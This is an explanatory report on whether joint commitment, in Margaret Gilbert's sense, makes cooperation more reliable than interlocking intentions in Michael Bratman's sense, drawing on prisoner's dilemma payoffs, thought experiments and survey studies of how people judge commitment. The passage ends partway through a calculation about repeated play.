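# Does genuine joint commitment make cooperation more reliable than merely cooperative behaviour?

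## What separates a joint commitment from behaviour that only looks cooperative?

A joint commitment is a commitment that two or more people make together and that none of them can cancel alone. Two friends who agree to take a walk have one, and so do business partners and bank robbers. Philosophers have argued for more than thirty years about what such a commitment is, and psychologists have more recently begun to test how it affects behaviour. People also cooperate all the time without any commitment, because it suits each of them. The practical question is whether a partner who has agreed to help is more reliable than one who happens to want the same thing, and the answer is not obvious.

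Suppose Ana and Ben are carrying a heavy table upstairs. In one version, Ana asked "Shall we take this up?" and Ben answered "Sure". In the other, they never discussed it. Ana wants to work at the table upstairs, Ben wants it out of the hallway because it blocks his bicycle, and each took an end on seeing the other reach for it. A neighbour watching them would see no difference between the two versions. Then a friend offers Ben a spare ticket to a concert that starts in ten minutes. If Ben puts his end down in the version without the agreement, Ana is unlucky and may think him inconsiderate. If he puts it down after saying "Sure", she can object that they were taking it up together, and he owes her an explanation. Whether the agreement also makes him less likely to put it down is a separate and harder question.

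It takes very little talk to get from one version to the other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on shared intentionality (the human capacity to act and think as a "we") uses almost exactly this exchange as its example of a joint commitment. According to the entry, partners may be tempted to opt out, so they begin with an agreement that entitles each to rebuke the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes an example from John Searle in which people scattered around a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, the same people make the same movements as dancers performing a piece set in the park. An observer could not tell the two cases apart from each person's movements, but only the dancers are doing something together. Searle attributed the difference to what they intend.

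### Terms

Merely cooperative behaviour means helping a partner or contributing to a common result without being bound to do so. Shared intention is whatever makes it true that two or more people intend to do something together. Michael Bratman explains it in terms of interlocking individual intentions, while Margaret Gilbert explains it in terms of joint commitment. Defection means dropping or betraying one's part in a cooperative activity for private gain. Someone who stops because of a back injury, or because their partner has released them, has not defected.

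This report uses "joint commitment" in Gilbert's sense. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert explains that people create a joint commitment by openly expressing to each other their readiness for it, under common knowledge (roughly, each knows that the other has done so, and knows that the other knows). Each then has the standing, or authority, to demand that the other conform and to rebuke the other for failing to. In Gilbert's example, Marta and José are walking to the bank together. If José stops dead, Marta can call him to account in a way that a passer-by cannot. If he announces that he is going home, she may well feel that he should have got her agreement first.

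Gilbert also describes Patty and Fred, who meet on Fifth Avenue and walk along talking, on the understanding that they will do so only as long as it suits both. Patty can stop wherever she likes without giving Fred grounds for complaint. Gilbert still counts this as doing something together, so cooperation can be uncommitted even when people are acting together rather than just side by side. Patty's freedom to leave is what matters for her reliability as a partner.

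### A game in which leaving pays

As long as Ana and Ben both want the table upstairs and neither can lift it alone, each does best by staying, whether or not they have an agreement. Blomberg, a philosopher who writes on intentional cooperation, lists carrying heavy furniture among the things people do together without interacting strategically, and that is usually true. To find out what a commitment adds, we need a case in which someone would do better by leaving.

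The standard one is the prisoner's dilemma, a game for two players who each choose, once and without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep faith or defect. The New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives it with these payoffs:

| | Partner keeps faith | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You keep faith** | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for your partner |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for your partner | 1 each |

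The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) sets out the reasoning for defecting. If your partner cooperates, you get 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If your partner defects, you get 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. So you do better by defecting whatever your partner does. Your partner faces the same payoffs, and if you both follow this reasoning, you each get 1 when you could each have had 3.

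Trusting your partner is not enough to make cooperating the better choice. If your partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns you 3*p* points on average, and defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Defecting therefore earns 1 + *p* more, and this advantage grows as your partner becomes more dependable. So if a commitment makes people reliable in this game, it must do more than assure each that the other will cooperate. It must either give them a motive to pass up the extra points or change the payoffs.

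Two players also can't get around the problem by taking turns exploiting each other, because they would average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 they get from steady cooperation.

The structure turns up in ordinary trade as well as among thieves. In the encyclopedia's example, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each does best by keeping their own cap and getting the other person's, but both do better if they swap than if they both keep what they have.

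The points must stand for material gains such as money. If they stood for everything a player cares about, including having given their word, a player who felt strongly enough bound by the commitment would no longer face these payoffs, and the game could not show the commitment's effect.

### Four parts of reliability

The most familiar part of joint commitment is persistence under temptation, which means staying with a partner even when one would gain by leaving. An experimenter can observe it by offering one partner something better halfway through a task and recording whether and how soon that partner leaves.

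Repair after lapses covers what partners do after one of them fails to do their part. Observers can record whether a person who left gave notice, apologised or came back, and whether the pair finished the job. Such behaviour appears early in life. *The Sense of Commitment* (Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich, 2016) describes experiments in which researchers tempted small children away from a joint game and noted whether those who left signalled that they were going, glanced back nervously or returned after a while.

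Predictability for partners is the degree to which others can foresee that someone will do his part, and plan on it. One can measure it by asking the partner, before any temptation to defect arises, to forecast or bet on what the person will do, and then comparing the forecast with what happens. Partners need to be able to count on the contribution, and foresight alone doesn't ensure this, since someone who always defects is perfectly predictable.

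The remaining part is answerability, which means being open to a partner's legitimate demand to explain, make good or accept blame. Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, discusses Gilbert's example of Jack and Sue, who are out walking together when Jack goes too fast for Sue to keep up. Anyone might criticise Jack, but Sue has a particular standing to do so because they are walking together, whereas Jack could tell a stranger that it was none of the stranger's business. An observer can compare what partners demand with what bystanders demand, and see how the person at fault responds. Tomasello (2019), in *The moral psychology of obligation*, names the responses to look for: protest from the wronged partner, and apologies, excuses, justifications and guilt from the partner at fault.

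These parts can occur separately. A neighbour who salts the shared steps every icy morning out of habit is persistent and predictable, but owes nobody an explanation if he forgets. A colleague who has promised to salt them may forget twice a month and make up for it each time.

Any comparison also needs to treat answerability separately. On Gilbert's account, joint commitment includes the standing to make demands of each other and rebuke each other, so committed partners are answerable to each other by definition. Experiments can show whether people use that standing and whether a demand affects the person who hears it.

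### What "genuine" can mean

People may call a commitment genuine in a normative sense, meaning that the parties owe each other something, or in a psychological sense, meaning that being bound moves them to act. Michael, in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment* (2022), makes a similar distinction between commitment as obligation and commitment as motivation, and points out that the existence of an obligation does not explain why anyone acts on it, since people are not always motivated to do what they are obliged to do.

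Gilbert describes a case where the normative fact is present with almost none of the psychology. Marta and José have agreed to walk to the bank, but each privately plans to make them give up on the way, Marta by starting a quarrel halfway and José by complaining about his knee. On Gilbert's account they remain jointly committed to getting there, though they are clearly not a reliable pair.

Michael and his colleagues describe the reverse case, adapting another of Gilbert's examples. Polly and Pam have fallen into the habit of smoking together on the balcony every afternoon, though they never agreed to do so. One day Polly stays away, and she may feel that she owes Pam an explanation. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of commitment, and Polly can have it even though it is doubtful whether she was ever committed.

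The obligation also need not be moral. Gilbert holds that people who jointly commit to something wicked gain the standing to demand that the others do their part, though they ought not to use it. Members of a gang could therefore be normatively bound by their commitment, and motivated by being bound, even if the commitment had no moral merit.

### What commitment is, and what it does

What has to be true for people to be jointly committed is a separate question from how their commitment affects what they do. The first question remains open. Philosophers disagree even about whether joint action always involves commitment. Stephen Butterfill's lecture *Joint Action* contrasts Gilbert's view that joint action and commitment are intrinsically connected with Bratman's view that they merely often occur together.

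Michael and Butterfill (2022), in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, tested how non-philosophers judge joint commitment. In their first experiment, 92 participants each read one of three stories in which Ned and Olive are on a hill and Olive tells a friend, "Our intention is to hike to the top of the hill". Participants rated the accuracy of her statement at 4.56 out of 5 when the two had simply planned the hike, 2.43 when both had secretly decided to turn back halfway, and 2.86 when they had never planned anything together. Asked whether Ned and Olive had a commitment to reach the top, participants gave ratings of 4.08, 2.43 and 2.89 respectively. On Gilbert's view, the commitment should have survived a secret change of mind, so these answers count against the claim that ordinary people think as she does.

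These results count less heavily against Gilbert's account of what binds people. As Michael and Butterfill acknowledge, participants may not have understood the key words as she does. Someone who understands "commitment" in the psychological sense will naturally say that two hikers who have both given up no longer have one.

Researchers can study whether joint commitment makes cooperation more reliable without settling that dispute, because all sides can recognise clear cases, such as an explicit agreement that both parties acknowledge. But they have to count broken commitments as commitments. If everyone who defects is said never to have been genuinely committed, then the claim that genuine commitment makes cooperation reliable is true only by definition. Gilbert's account has an advantage here because it holds that a party who leaves without the other's agreement is still bound and has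 failed to do what the commitment required.

### The rivals

A partner who stays after making a commitment may have stayed for some other reason. A comparison with partners who made no commitment is fair only if any such reason is absent or equally strong in both groups.

The simplest alternative explanation for cooperation is that people's interests coincide. If Ben wants the hallway clear more than he wants to go to the concert, his saying "Sure" doesn't explain why he stays. If he stays even when tempted by something he wants more than a clear hallway, coinciding interests no longer explain it.

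Fear of losing future dealings is harder to remove. When the same two people play the game repeatedly, each can punish today's defection tomorrow, so cooperating may benefit even a selfish player. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in 1950. The players did not defect in every round, but the mathematician John Nash objected that this did not show that defecting would be irrational in a single round. Reputation has the same effect across partners, since someone known for walking out will find it harder to recruit the next person. A single meeting between strangers who will never learn each other's names removes most of this fear.

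Commitment is also hard to separate from reputation, because people who give their word in public risk their reputation if they break it. *On Commitments and Other Uncertainty Reduction Tools* (Michael and Pacherie, 2014) distinguishes between the recipient of a commitment, to whom it is made and who can hold the maker to it, and the audience, who merely know about it. If Peter tells his family that he intends to exercise more, they can tease him for failing, but he owes them nothing unless he promised them. A commitment with a recipient and no audience is therefore a better test of the effect of commitment itself than one made in front of a crowd.

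Penalties raise the same difficulty. If a contract fined defectors more than 2 points, keeping the agreement would become the better choice whatever the partner did, and nobody would need to care about having agreed. Thomas Hobbes thought promises depend on something like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes his view that words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed without fear of some coercive power. According to the same entry, David Hume thought that self-interest first obliges people to keep promises and that a moral sentiment is added later. On Hume's account, a study of adults may well find both motives in one person, which is a reason to remove the self-interest before attributing cooperation to the promise.

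Habit can make people very dependable without any commitment. Michael and Pacherie remark that a person who will brush his teeth tonight anyway has no need to commit to it. Partners who have always carried furniture together may do it again just out of habit, so better tests of joint commitment use unfamiliar tasks.

General kindness is the motive most easily mistaken for commitment. Ben may stay because he dislikes leaving anyone stranded on a staircase, and he would have stayed even without an agreement. Gilbert lists not wanting to let the others down among the motives for honouring a joint commitment, and to an observer this looks much like kindness. To tell them apart, an experimenter can give similar people the same chance to leave a partner in equal need, some with an agreement and some without. The experimenter should decide who makes the agreement, since people who readily agree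 may be kinder than average to begin with.

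## Why would a joint commitment hold better than matching intentions?

Gilbert and Bratman have argued for decades about what acting together is. In a 2021 debate at an online session of the American Philosophical Association, Gilbert recast the dispute as one about stability. She claimed that a joint commitment gives people something to hold them together when one of them would rather leave, and that merely having the right intentions does not. Bratman thinks partners are held together by more than aims that happen to coincide, so judging her claim requires looking at his account.

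### Bratman's five conditions

Bratman starts from individual planning. Someone who plans to visit her sister in Boston next month has to work out how to get there, has to pass up a ticket to Paris that would clash with the visit, and has reason not to reconsider unless she learns something new. Bratman takes an intention to be a state subject to these demands of coherence, consistency and stability. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) argues that the elements of individual planning, suitably related between two people, are enough for a shared intention. He leaves open whether there are other ways to have one.

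In his example, two people intend to travel to Boston together. He sets five conditions:

1. Each intends that the two of them travel there.
2. Each intends that this come about partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other into the trunk of a car.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other on the way.
4. Each one's intention will persist, other things equal, if and only if the other's does.
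5. All of this is more or less out in the open between them.

Bratman needs the fourth condition, persistence interdependence, to answer the objection that Ana can hardly intend that she and Ben carry the table upstairs if she has no control over whether Ben does his part. If Ben's intention will last as long as hers does, Ana can be fairly confident that keeping her own intention will sustain his, and that they will therefore get the table upstairs.

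Bratman mentions three things that could make intentions interdependent in this way. The trip may be no fun alone. Each traveller may need the other's help, say in boarding the plane. Or they may have exchanged promises, which morally oblige each to continue as long as the other does. He does not regard promises as essential.

The phrase "if and only if" covers two dispositions. Ben's intention lasts *only if* Ana's does, so he will give up when she gives up. It also lasts *if* Ana's does, so he will not give up while she carries on. Only the second disposition protects Ana from being left on the staircase. Suppose that each of them has an independent one-in-five chance of meeting a temptation strong enough to draw a person away. If a tempted partner stays whenever the other perseveres, the project collapses only when both are tempted, and it survives 96% of the time. If a tempted partner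 quits and the other follows, it collapses when either is tempted, and it survives 64% of the time. The two intentions last or lapse together in both cases, so both fit Bratman's condition.

Shared enjoyment and mutual need mostly give each person a reason to quit when the other does. If the trip is no fun alone, Ben has reason to drop it when Ana does. While she still wants to go, he has a reason to go only as long as the trip is better than his alternatives, and a spare concert ticket can change that. In the prisoner's dilemma, there are no such reasons to cooperate, because defecting is better for each player whatever the other does. A promise, by contrast, obliges Ben to continue even when something better turns up. When people are tempted to quit, their cooperation therefore depends mostly on obligation, which Bratman treats as an optional source of interdependence.

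### Dee and the two firms

Gilbert (2022) highlights this weakness with a story in *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, her response to Bratman's 2021 lecture.

In a thought experiment, Dee wants to buy human-like creatures that will carry a heavy table up the steps to her house, play string quartets, and play together nicely in their free time. Two firms bid for the job. The Bratman firm offers planners that meet the five conditions. It notes in its proposal, as Bratman did in his lecture, that the creatures will not have lost control over their own intentions. As Dee understands intentions, they can fade, and their owners can cancel them. Unless these "intentions" are something new that single agents don't have, a creature that is drawn to something else can change its mind and leave, and Dee would like some safeguard against that.

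The firm offers to add a moral sense but can't guarantee the results. It admits that some moralists, such as Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended egoism, think people are morally free to do whatever they want. Dee worries that a creature that adopted Rand's views would quit whenever it felt like it.

Dee turns to the Gilbert firm, whose creatures understand what a joint commitment is and can make one. She feels that they will be more reliable, but fears that constant demands and rebukes will make them unhappy. After the firm assures her that the creatures need not issue any rebukes, and that they will also owe each other help and encouragement, she signs.

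Dee's preference is Gilbert's own, so it is not evidence of how such creatures would behave. Gilbert gives the argument behind it, without the story, in *Shared intention and personal intentions* (2009). Bratman had proposed to identify shared intention with whatever coordinates people's plans and gives them a framework for bargaining. Gilbert replied that joint commitments do both better because they are more stable, and so have a stronger claim to be called shared intentions.

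### What Gilbert relies on

Gilbert relies on three features of joint commitment. One is that it takes priority over contrary inclinations. If Ana and Ben are jointly committed to taking the table up, Ben ought to do his part unless weightier considerations defeat the commitment, and his wanting to hear the concert is not such a consideration. This "ought" is rational rather than moral. She also holds that personal intentions and decisions take priority over inclinations, so this feature alone would give Dee no reason to prefer her firm.

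Unlike a personal intention, a joint commitment can't be rescinded by one person alone. When Ben drops a personal intention, the "ought" that came with it goes too. But only whoever made a commitment can cancel it, and two people make a joint commitment together. In another of Gilbert's examples, Queenie and Rom are walking to a nearby town to shop. Queenie can't end their commitment just by announcing halfway that she isn't going any further, any more than José can end his by announcing that he is going home.

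In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert uses Bratman's term "persistence-interdependent" for the parties' individual commitments, because they last exactly as long as the joint commitment they derive from. On her account, a private change of mind does not alter what each person is bound to do.

The remaining feature is directed obligation, an obligation owed to a particular person. Earlier on the road, Rom asks Queenie to hurry up and she says sorry. Gilbert takes the apology as an acknowledgment that Rom has the standing to complain. Standing is more than the ability to give orders. A robber with a gun can order people to hand over their money, and will probably get it, but has no standing to demand it.

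Gilbert explains where standing comes from by drawing on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's suggestion that to demand something, in this sense, is to demand it as one's own. By creating the commitment together, Queenie and Rom have "put their dibs" on each other's future actions. Rom therefore already has a kind of claim to Queenie's walking, and he can demand it beforehand or rebuke her if she stops. He would keep that standing even if a rebuke would cause her a grave physical crisis, which would usually make it wrong to rebuke her.

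### Bratman's replies

Bratman accepts that a party can end a shared intention by changing his mind, and sees no defect in that. He considers a version of the experiment described earlier in which Ned, hiking with Olive, privately decides to go only halfway. Gilbert thinks the two still share an intention to reach the top. In a reply that Michael and Butterfill quote, Bratman says they no longer do. He takes the same view of Marta and José, who each plan to sabotage their walk to the bank. Their agreement may leave them with obligations, and others may criticise them for ignoring these, but their actual intentions explain only why the walk will break down.

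Bratman thinks that ordinary morality often binds partners to each other. People who cooperate usually give each other assurances or encourage each other to rely on them, and there is a general moral pressure to be helpful and courteous. All this can support persistence interdependence. But he thinks that anyone who asserts such an obligation has to defend the moral principle behind it, which is hard in some cases. The activity may be trivial, or it may be torture. One partner may have coerced or deceived the other, or both may have been reading Ayn Rand and insist that there are no obligations. Two such readers could still play in a quartet, because the cellist's intention that they play the piece together keeps her in time with the viola without her having to think about what she owes anyone.

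Gilbert answers several of these cases. On her reading, two duet singers who each reserve the right to change their minds have made a side agreement to proceed as if they had no obligations. Someone who agrees to play tennis because the other player threatens to blow up his house does owe the game, in her sense, though he may be justified in staying away and the other player may be wrong to complain. Many readers will doubt that verdict, but who is right hardly matters for Dee, because an obligation that the victim may justifiably ignore gives a partner very little assurance.

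Bratman also argues that his theory is simpler, since it explains acting together without adding anything fundamentally new to individual planning. Gilbert says hers is simpler because it has one clause where his has several, and she points out that joint commitment also explains agreements and collective beliefs. Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, calls the dispute over simplicity roughly a draw. He argues that Bratman also introduces something new, because a shared intention is not an intention in the everyday sense, and that Gilbert can explain in familiar terms how a joint commitment arises, namely through an agreement. Dee is not choosing between theories, though, and the simpler theory might describe the less reliable creatures.

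Smith thinks Bratman's shared intention and joint commitment require much the same of partners, who must persist through difficulties, be flexible about their roles and help each other. He thinks they differ in how they end. Any party can end a shared intention by dropping their own part of it, while a joint commitment lasts until the parties fulfil it or agree to end it. Smith compares being jointly committed to having made a promise, in that people committed themselves in the past and have neither fulfilled nor cancelled the commitment since. That past act affects their behaviour only through what they remember and believe about it.

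### Does being bound stop anyone from leaving?

If Smith is right, a Bratmanian shared intention motivates people for as long as it exists, because it is made of their intentions, but it can disappear when one of them gets a better offer. A joint commitment would survive that offer, but the people who made it might no longer be trying to carry it out.

Gilbert therefore has to explain how a commitment that survives a change of mind affects what people do. Ben cannot cancel the commitment alone, so he is still bound when his friend offers him the ticket. If he understands this, he has a reason to stay even if he changes his mind. And if he acts on such reasons, he is more likely to stay. Only this last step concerns what Ben will do, and it depends on his character. The fact that he cannot cancel alone implies only that he would wrong Ana by leaving.

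Gilbert does not deny that Queenie can decide to stop walking, but holds that Queenie can't make stopping faultless just by deciding to. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* also acknowledges that a pair with contrary private goals is less likely to reach its collective goal.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner keeps faith gets 5 points for defecting and 3 for keeping faith. If the player's character makes honouring the commitment worth another *w* points to them, keeping faith is the better choice only when 3 + *w* is greater than 5, so *w* must exceed 2. Gilbert's argument gives us reason to expect *w* to be above zero in anyone who understands joint commitments and cares about what they owe. We can find out only by observation whether *w* is large enough to outweigh a given temptation.

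Dee's comparison is also somewhat unfair to the Bratman firm. She worries that its creatures will read Ayn Rand and stop caring about morality, but she doesn't ask whether the Gilbert firm's creatures might stop caring about their joint commitments. In its prospectus, the Gilbert firm offers creatures that can understand and make these commitments, but such a creature could know what it owes its partner and still go to the concert.

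Suppose the two firms' creatures are equally conscientious. Gilbert's creatures still have an advantage, though a smaller one than Dee imagines. Bratman's norm of stability discourages people from reconsidering a plan without new information. An unexpected ticket is new information, so Ben could reconsider and leave without being irrational. But if he is jointly committed, he can't settle the matter alone, and he wrongs Ana if he leaves without asking her.

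The advantage of joint commitment shrinks further once the Bratmanian pair have exchanged promises, because Bratman's view then also implies that Ben wrongs Ana by leaving. The advantage is greatest where people have drifted into doing something together without promises or assurances, but those are also the cases where it is most doubtful that they owe each other anything. Ana must also already have some reason to think Ben has a conscience before she can rely on it.

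### Saboteurs and shoppers

*Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment* (Kopec and Miller, 2018) gives two counterexamples to Gilbert's definition of shared intention. They also bear on reliability, since they show that joint commitment and cooperation can each occur without the other.

In the first case, a wartime government asks for volunteers to build a strategically important bridge. Every volunteer happens to be a conscientious objector who secretly means to obstruct the war effort. They all openly agree to do their part, and they look like a well-functioning team. But one loses a crucial piece of equipment, another mixes the concrete wrongly, and they never finish. Kopec and Miller find it obvious that the volunteers do not share an intention to build the bridge. Yet on Gilbert's theory, their open agreement is enough for a joint commitment.

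Gilbert could reply that people must sincerely intend to do their part when they commit themselves. Kopec and Miller answer that the volunteers might have been sincere at first and turned against the project only after learning the war was unjust. They also think it would be odd for personal intentions to matter so much in creating a shared intention and so little in maintaining it.

Gilbert could instead insist that the saboteurs do share an intention in her sense, which would make the dispute largely about a word. Even so, the team would be of no use to Dee. All its members are bound, and each has the standing to rebuke the others. But that standing can deter only lapses that a partner can recognise, and the members disguise their sabotage as blunders, so nobody knows there is anything to rebuke.

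In the other case, a store manager offers two strangers a $500 gift certificate each if together they can bring the ingredients for an ice cream sundae to a checkout within twenty seconds. The buzzer sounds before they can speak. Each sprints to the nearer side of the store, glancing back to check that the other is doing the same, and they succeed. Kopec and Miller argue that the shoppers acted together, and so shared an intention, but had no joint commitment, because neither could justifiably have rebuked the other for wandering off to do her usual shopping. They suspect that readers who disagree are thinking of a moral duty to help others when doing so is easy. They suggest that a rebuke would seem out of place if the prize were only congratulations over the loudspeaker.

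This counterexample is weaker. Gilbert allows shared intentions to arise without an agreement, as when Jake and Kirsten, told to go to London together, exchange pleased glances and begin planning the trip. The shoppers' backward glances might create a shared intention in the same way. Even if Kopec and Miller are right that the shoppers have no commitment, both stand to gain $500 by staying and neither has anywhere better to go. Gilbert and Bratman can both accept that people with the same interests can cooperate very well for twenty seconds without being bound.

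### Unexpected events

Joint commitments may also be less durable than the rule against unilateral cancellation suggests. Andersen and Andersen, in *The Impersistence of Joint Commitments*, accept Gilbert's theory and describe how such a commitment can end without anyone rescinding it.

Alex, Brian and Corinne have agreed to make lasagna at Brian's house in the evening, but a violent storm blows in and the authorities advise people to stay indoors. Andersen and Andersen reject the view that the agreement had an unspoken condition about safety and lapsed when that condition failed. If Alex lived in Brian's building, the two of them could still cook, and the commitment would still exist. Whether Corinne breached it by staying at home would then depend on where Alex lives.

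They propose a longer explanation. Because Alex and Corinne can no longer reasonably get there, Brian becomes morally obliged to waive his right to rebuke them. Alex and Corinne expect him to see this, so they stay at home. That violates the commitment, and the violation ends it because Brian has nobody left to cook with.

Gilbert describes a simpler case, which Andersen and Andersen quote. Two people agree to go to the beach today, as one wishes, and to the movies tomorrow, as the other wishes. If one of them fails to turn up at the beach, the other is no longer bound to go to the movies. So a person who has no power to cancel a commitment can sometimes destroy it by breaking it. Doing so wrongs the partner, who still loses the insurance the commitment provided.

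Few people would call Corinne unreliable for staying off the roads, but Dee should be concerned that Corinne's sense of safety depends on what she thinks Brian will excuse. Andersen and Andersen say explicitly that whether a commitment persists depends on the parties' moral intuitions, and someone who accepts more excuses will find the same commitment much easier to break.

Moral obligations can also make a commitment last longer. In another version, Brian's daughter is turning six, he has her 19 classmates in the house, and he can't make dinner for them alone. Alex and Corinne then have to try hard to find a safe way through the storm. Andersen and Andersen attribute the difference to what Alex and Corinne morally owe Brian and the children, because it is unclear how the non-moral obligations in a joint commitment could grow with the importance of the activity. That fits Bratman's view rather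 well, because the extra obligation comes from ordinary morality when it matters most that a partner turns up.

The plan can also change while the people stay together. If the meat turns out to be bad, the commitment to make that lasagna ends. But Andersen and Andersen think a more general commitment to cook together survives, and the three may make a vegetable lasagna instead.

### What do people think they are bound by?

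Gilbert holds that people who share an intention understand that it binds them in the way she describes. Her case for stability depends on this, since a commitment won't keep Ben from leaving if he believes it has lapsed. Michael and Butterfill tested whether non-philosophers share this understanding. Their first experiment, reported earlier, went against Gilbert, and they ran two more.

For the second experiment they suspected that the phrase "our intention" had confused people, so Olive now told her friend "We will walk to the top of the hill". The three stories were otherwise the same, and 91 people took part. The third experiment used a tennis match, since neither player can carry on alone. Roz and Dan have decided to play five sets, and in one version each privately decides during the second set to stop when it ends. Roz then tells a friend, "We are playing a 5-set match." This time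 there were 63 participants and no story without a plan. Average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows:

| | Plan intact | Both secretly gave up | No joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hill: statement accurate** | 4.50 | 2.44 | 2.71 |
| **Hill: they have a commitment** | 4.19 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| **Tennis: statement accurate** | 3.88 | 3.47 | not tested |
| **Tennis: they have a commitment** | 3.70 | 2.83 | not tested |

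In the hill story, participants treated two people who had both given up much like two people who had never planned anything. In the tennis story, the secret change of mind did not significantly affect whether Roz's statement seemed accurate, as Gilbert would predict, but it did lower the ratings for commitment. The accuracy result may be only weak support for Gilbert, because a match that began as a five-set match can still sound like one while the players are on court.

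Participants' ratings of obligation did not differ significantly between the stories in any of the three experiments. Michael and Butterfill suspect that "obligation" sounds too strong for a casual outing. In both hill experiments, people who gave higher ratings for commitment also tended to rate the statement about the shared plan as more accurate, which gives Gilbert some support. That link did not appear in the tennis experiment.

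In all these stories both partners had changed their minds, whereas Dee worries about one creature leaving while the other still wants to go on. Michael and Butterfill acknowledge that Gilbert could be right about that case even if she is wrong about theirs. They cite a 2021 study by Gomez-Lavin and Rachar that comes closer to Dee's case. Participants thought that someone leaving a joint action should notify the partner but did not need permission. Löhr has objected that the researchers asked whether people "have to" get permission but only whether they "should" give notice, and this difference in wording may explain part of the result. If the result holds up with matched wording, ordinary people feel less tightly bound than Gilbert thinks, since they believe they can leave without permission as long as they tell their partner.

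## How does a commitment make a partner predictable?

Ana has to decide whether to lift her end of the table before she can see what Ben will do on the stairs. He would wrong her by leaving, but that helps her decide only if she can count on him to care. In their paper on uncertainty reduction, Michael and Pacherie suggest that commitments are so common in joint action because they make partners more predictable to each other. They spend most of the paper on two objections to this idea.

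### What partners are unsure about

Motivational uncertainty is uncertainty about whether partners want the same thing and will keep wanting it. In Michael and Pacherie's example, you are unlikely to start a walking tour of Scotland with someone who might give up after a few days and leave you alone on Rannoch Moor.

Instrumental uncertainty is uncertainty about how to carry out the plan. Even if Andrew is a keen, experienced hiker who never gives up, the two of you may not know what time of year to go, how many miles a day to plan for, or who should book the beds.

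Common ground uncertainty concerns what partners mutually know. Suppose you and Andrew have each privately decided on the same route in May. If neither of you knows what the other has decided, neither will buy a train ticket.

A short exchange can reduce three kinds of uncertainty between partners. If you say "Shall we do that route in May? I'll book the trains" and Andrew agrees, you each know that the other wants to go, what the plan is, and that the other knows this too. For Michael and Pacherie, the risk of failure only has to fall far enough to make acting together worth attempting.

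A commitment can often make a partner predictable just by providing information. In the stag hunt, a standard game about coordination, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. If one says "I'm going for the stag" and the other believes it, both do best by going for the stag, so neither needs to be bound. In the prisoner's dilemma, where such an assurance isn't enough, a commitment has to reduce one player's uncertainty about the other's motives, which is much harder.

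### Why believe a commitment?

Michael and Pacherie borrow an example from Hume. Two farmers, Frank and Sally, need each other's help with the corn harvest, and Sally's corn ripens first. Once Frank has helped her, she will have nothing left to gain from helping him. He foresees this and doesn't help her, she doesn't help him, and both bring in less corn than they could have. Sally could promise to help. But if Frank doubts that she will still be motivated to keep her promise once her own corn is in, the promise gives him no reason to expect her help. The credibility problem is that a commitment reassures a partner only if the partner already has reason to think the other will keep it.

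A contract with a heavy fine would solve the farmers' problem. Michael discusses a case from the economist Thomas Schelling in which a contract is useless. A kidnapper would release his hostage but fears the hostage will testify against him. The hostage can promise not to, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him, and only the courts the kidnapper wants to avoid could enforce a contract. Schelling's solution is for the hostage to confess to another crime and give the kidnapper the evidence. The hostage then keeps quiet because he fears the kidnapper will reveal it, so his promise hardly matters.

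Most people who agree to carry a table or go for a walk don't exchange contracts or incriminating evidence, yet they usually keep their word. Michael and Pacherie call Gilbert's account incomplete because it doesn't explain why people do what they are obliged to do. To be predictable as well as persistent, Ben must have a strong enough motive to keep his commitment, and Ana must be able to tell that he has it.

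### Do partners need commitments at all?

The other objection is that commitments may be superfluous, since people become predictable to each other in many other ways. People in adjacent rocking chairs tend to fall into the same rhythm, even if experimenters have given the chairs different natural tempos. Partners exaggerate their movements to make them easier to read. People know from conventions and routines who does what before anyone has spoken. People's motives can also align without an agreement. Strangers favour their own group even when psychologists have sorted them only by whether they overestimate or underestimate the number of dots in a picture. Sympathy and guilt also restrain people who haven't promised anything.

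Michael and Pacherie reply that commitments work largely through these other processes. Announcing a commitment can create a new expectation, so that breaking the commitment would make one person ashamed and another angry. It can also make an existing expectation harder to ignore, or lead people to pay more attention to each other, which helps them coordinate. If Phil and Susan agree to keep the house tidy, Phil may start watching what Susan does, perhaps hoping that she has been getting lazy too.

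Rapport may in turn lower the risk enough for people to be willing to commit themselves. And if people keep most commitments, for whatever reason, others learn to rely on commitments without checking the motives behind each one. Ana may therefore be right to rely on Ben simply because most people who say "Sure" carry the table to the top.

This reply shows that commitments can be useful, but not that they are useful because they bind people. If a commitment works by triggering guilt or attention, anything else that triggered them might work as well. So for each proposed solution to the credibility problem, we should ask whether Ben would still have the motive if he had never agreed to anything.

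### Future dealings

Suppose Ana and Ben play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and that after every round there is a probability *d* that they will play another. Each keeps faith until the other defects, and then defects in every later round. If Ben always keeps faith, he can expect 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*) points. If he defects now, he gets 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping faith is at least as good when

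3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At exactly 0.5, Ben can expect 6 points whether he cooperates or defects. At 0.9, he can expect 30 points for cooperating and 14 for defecting.

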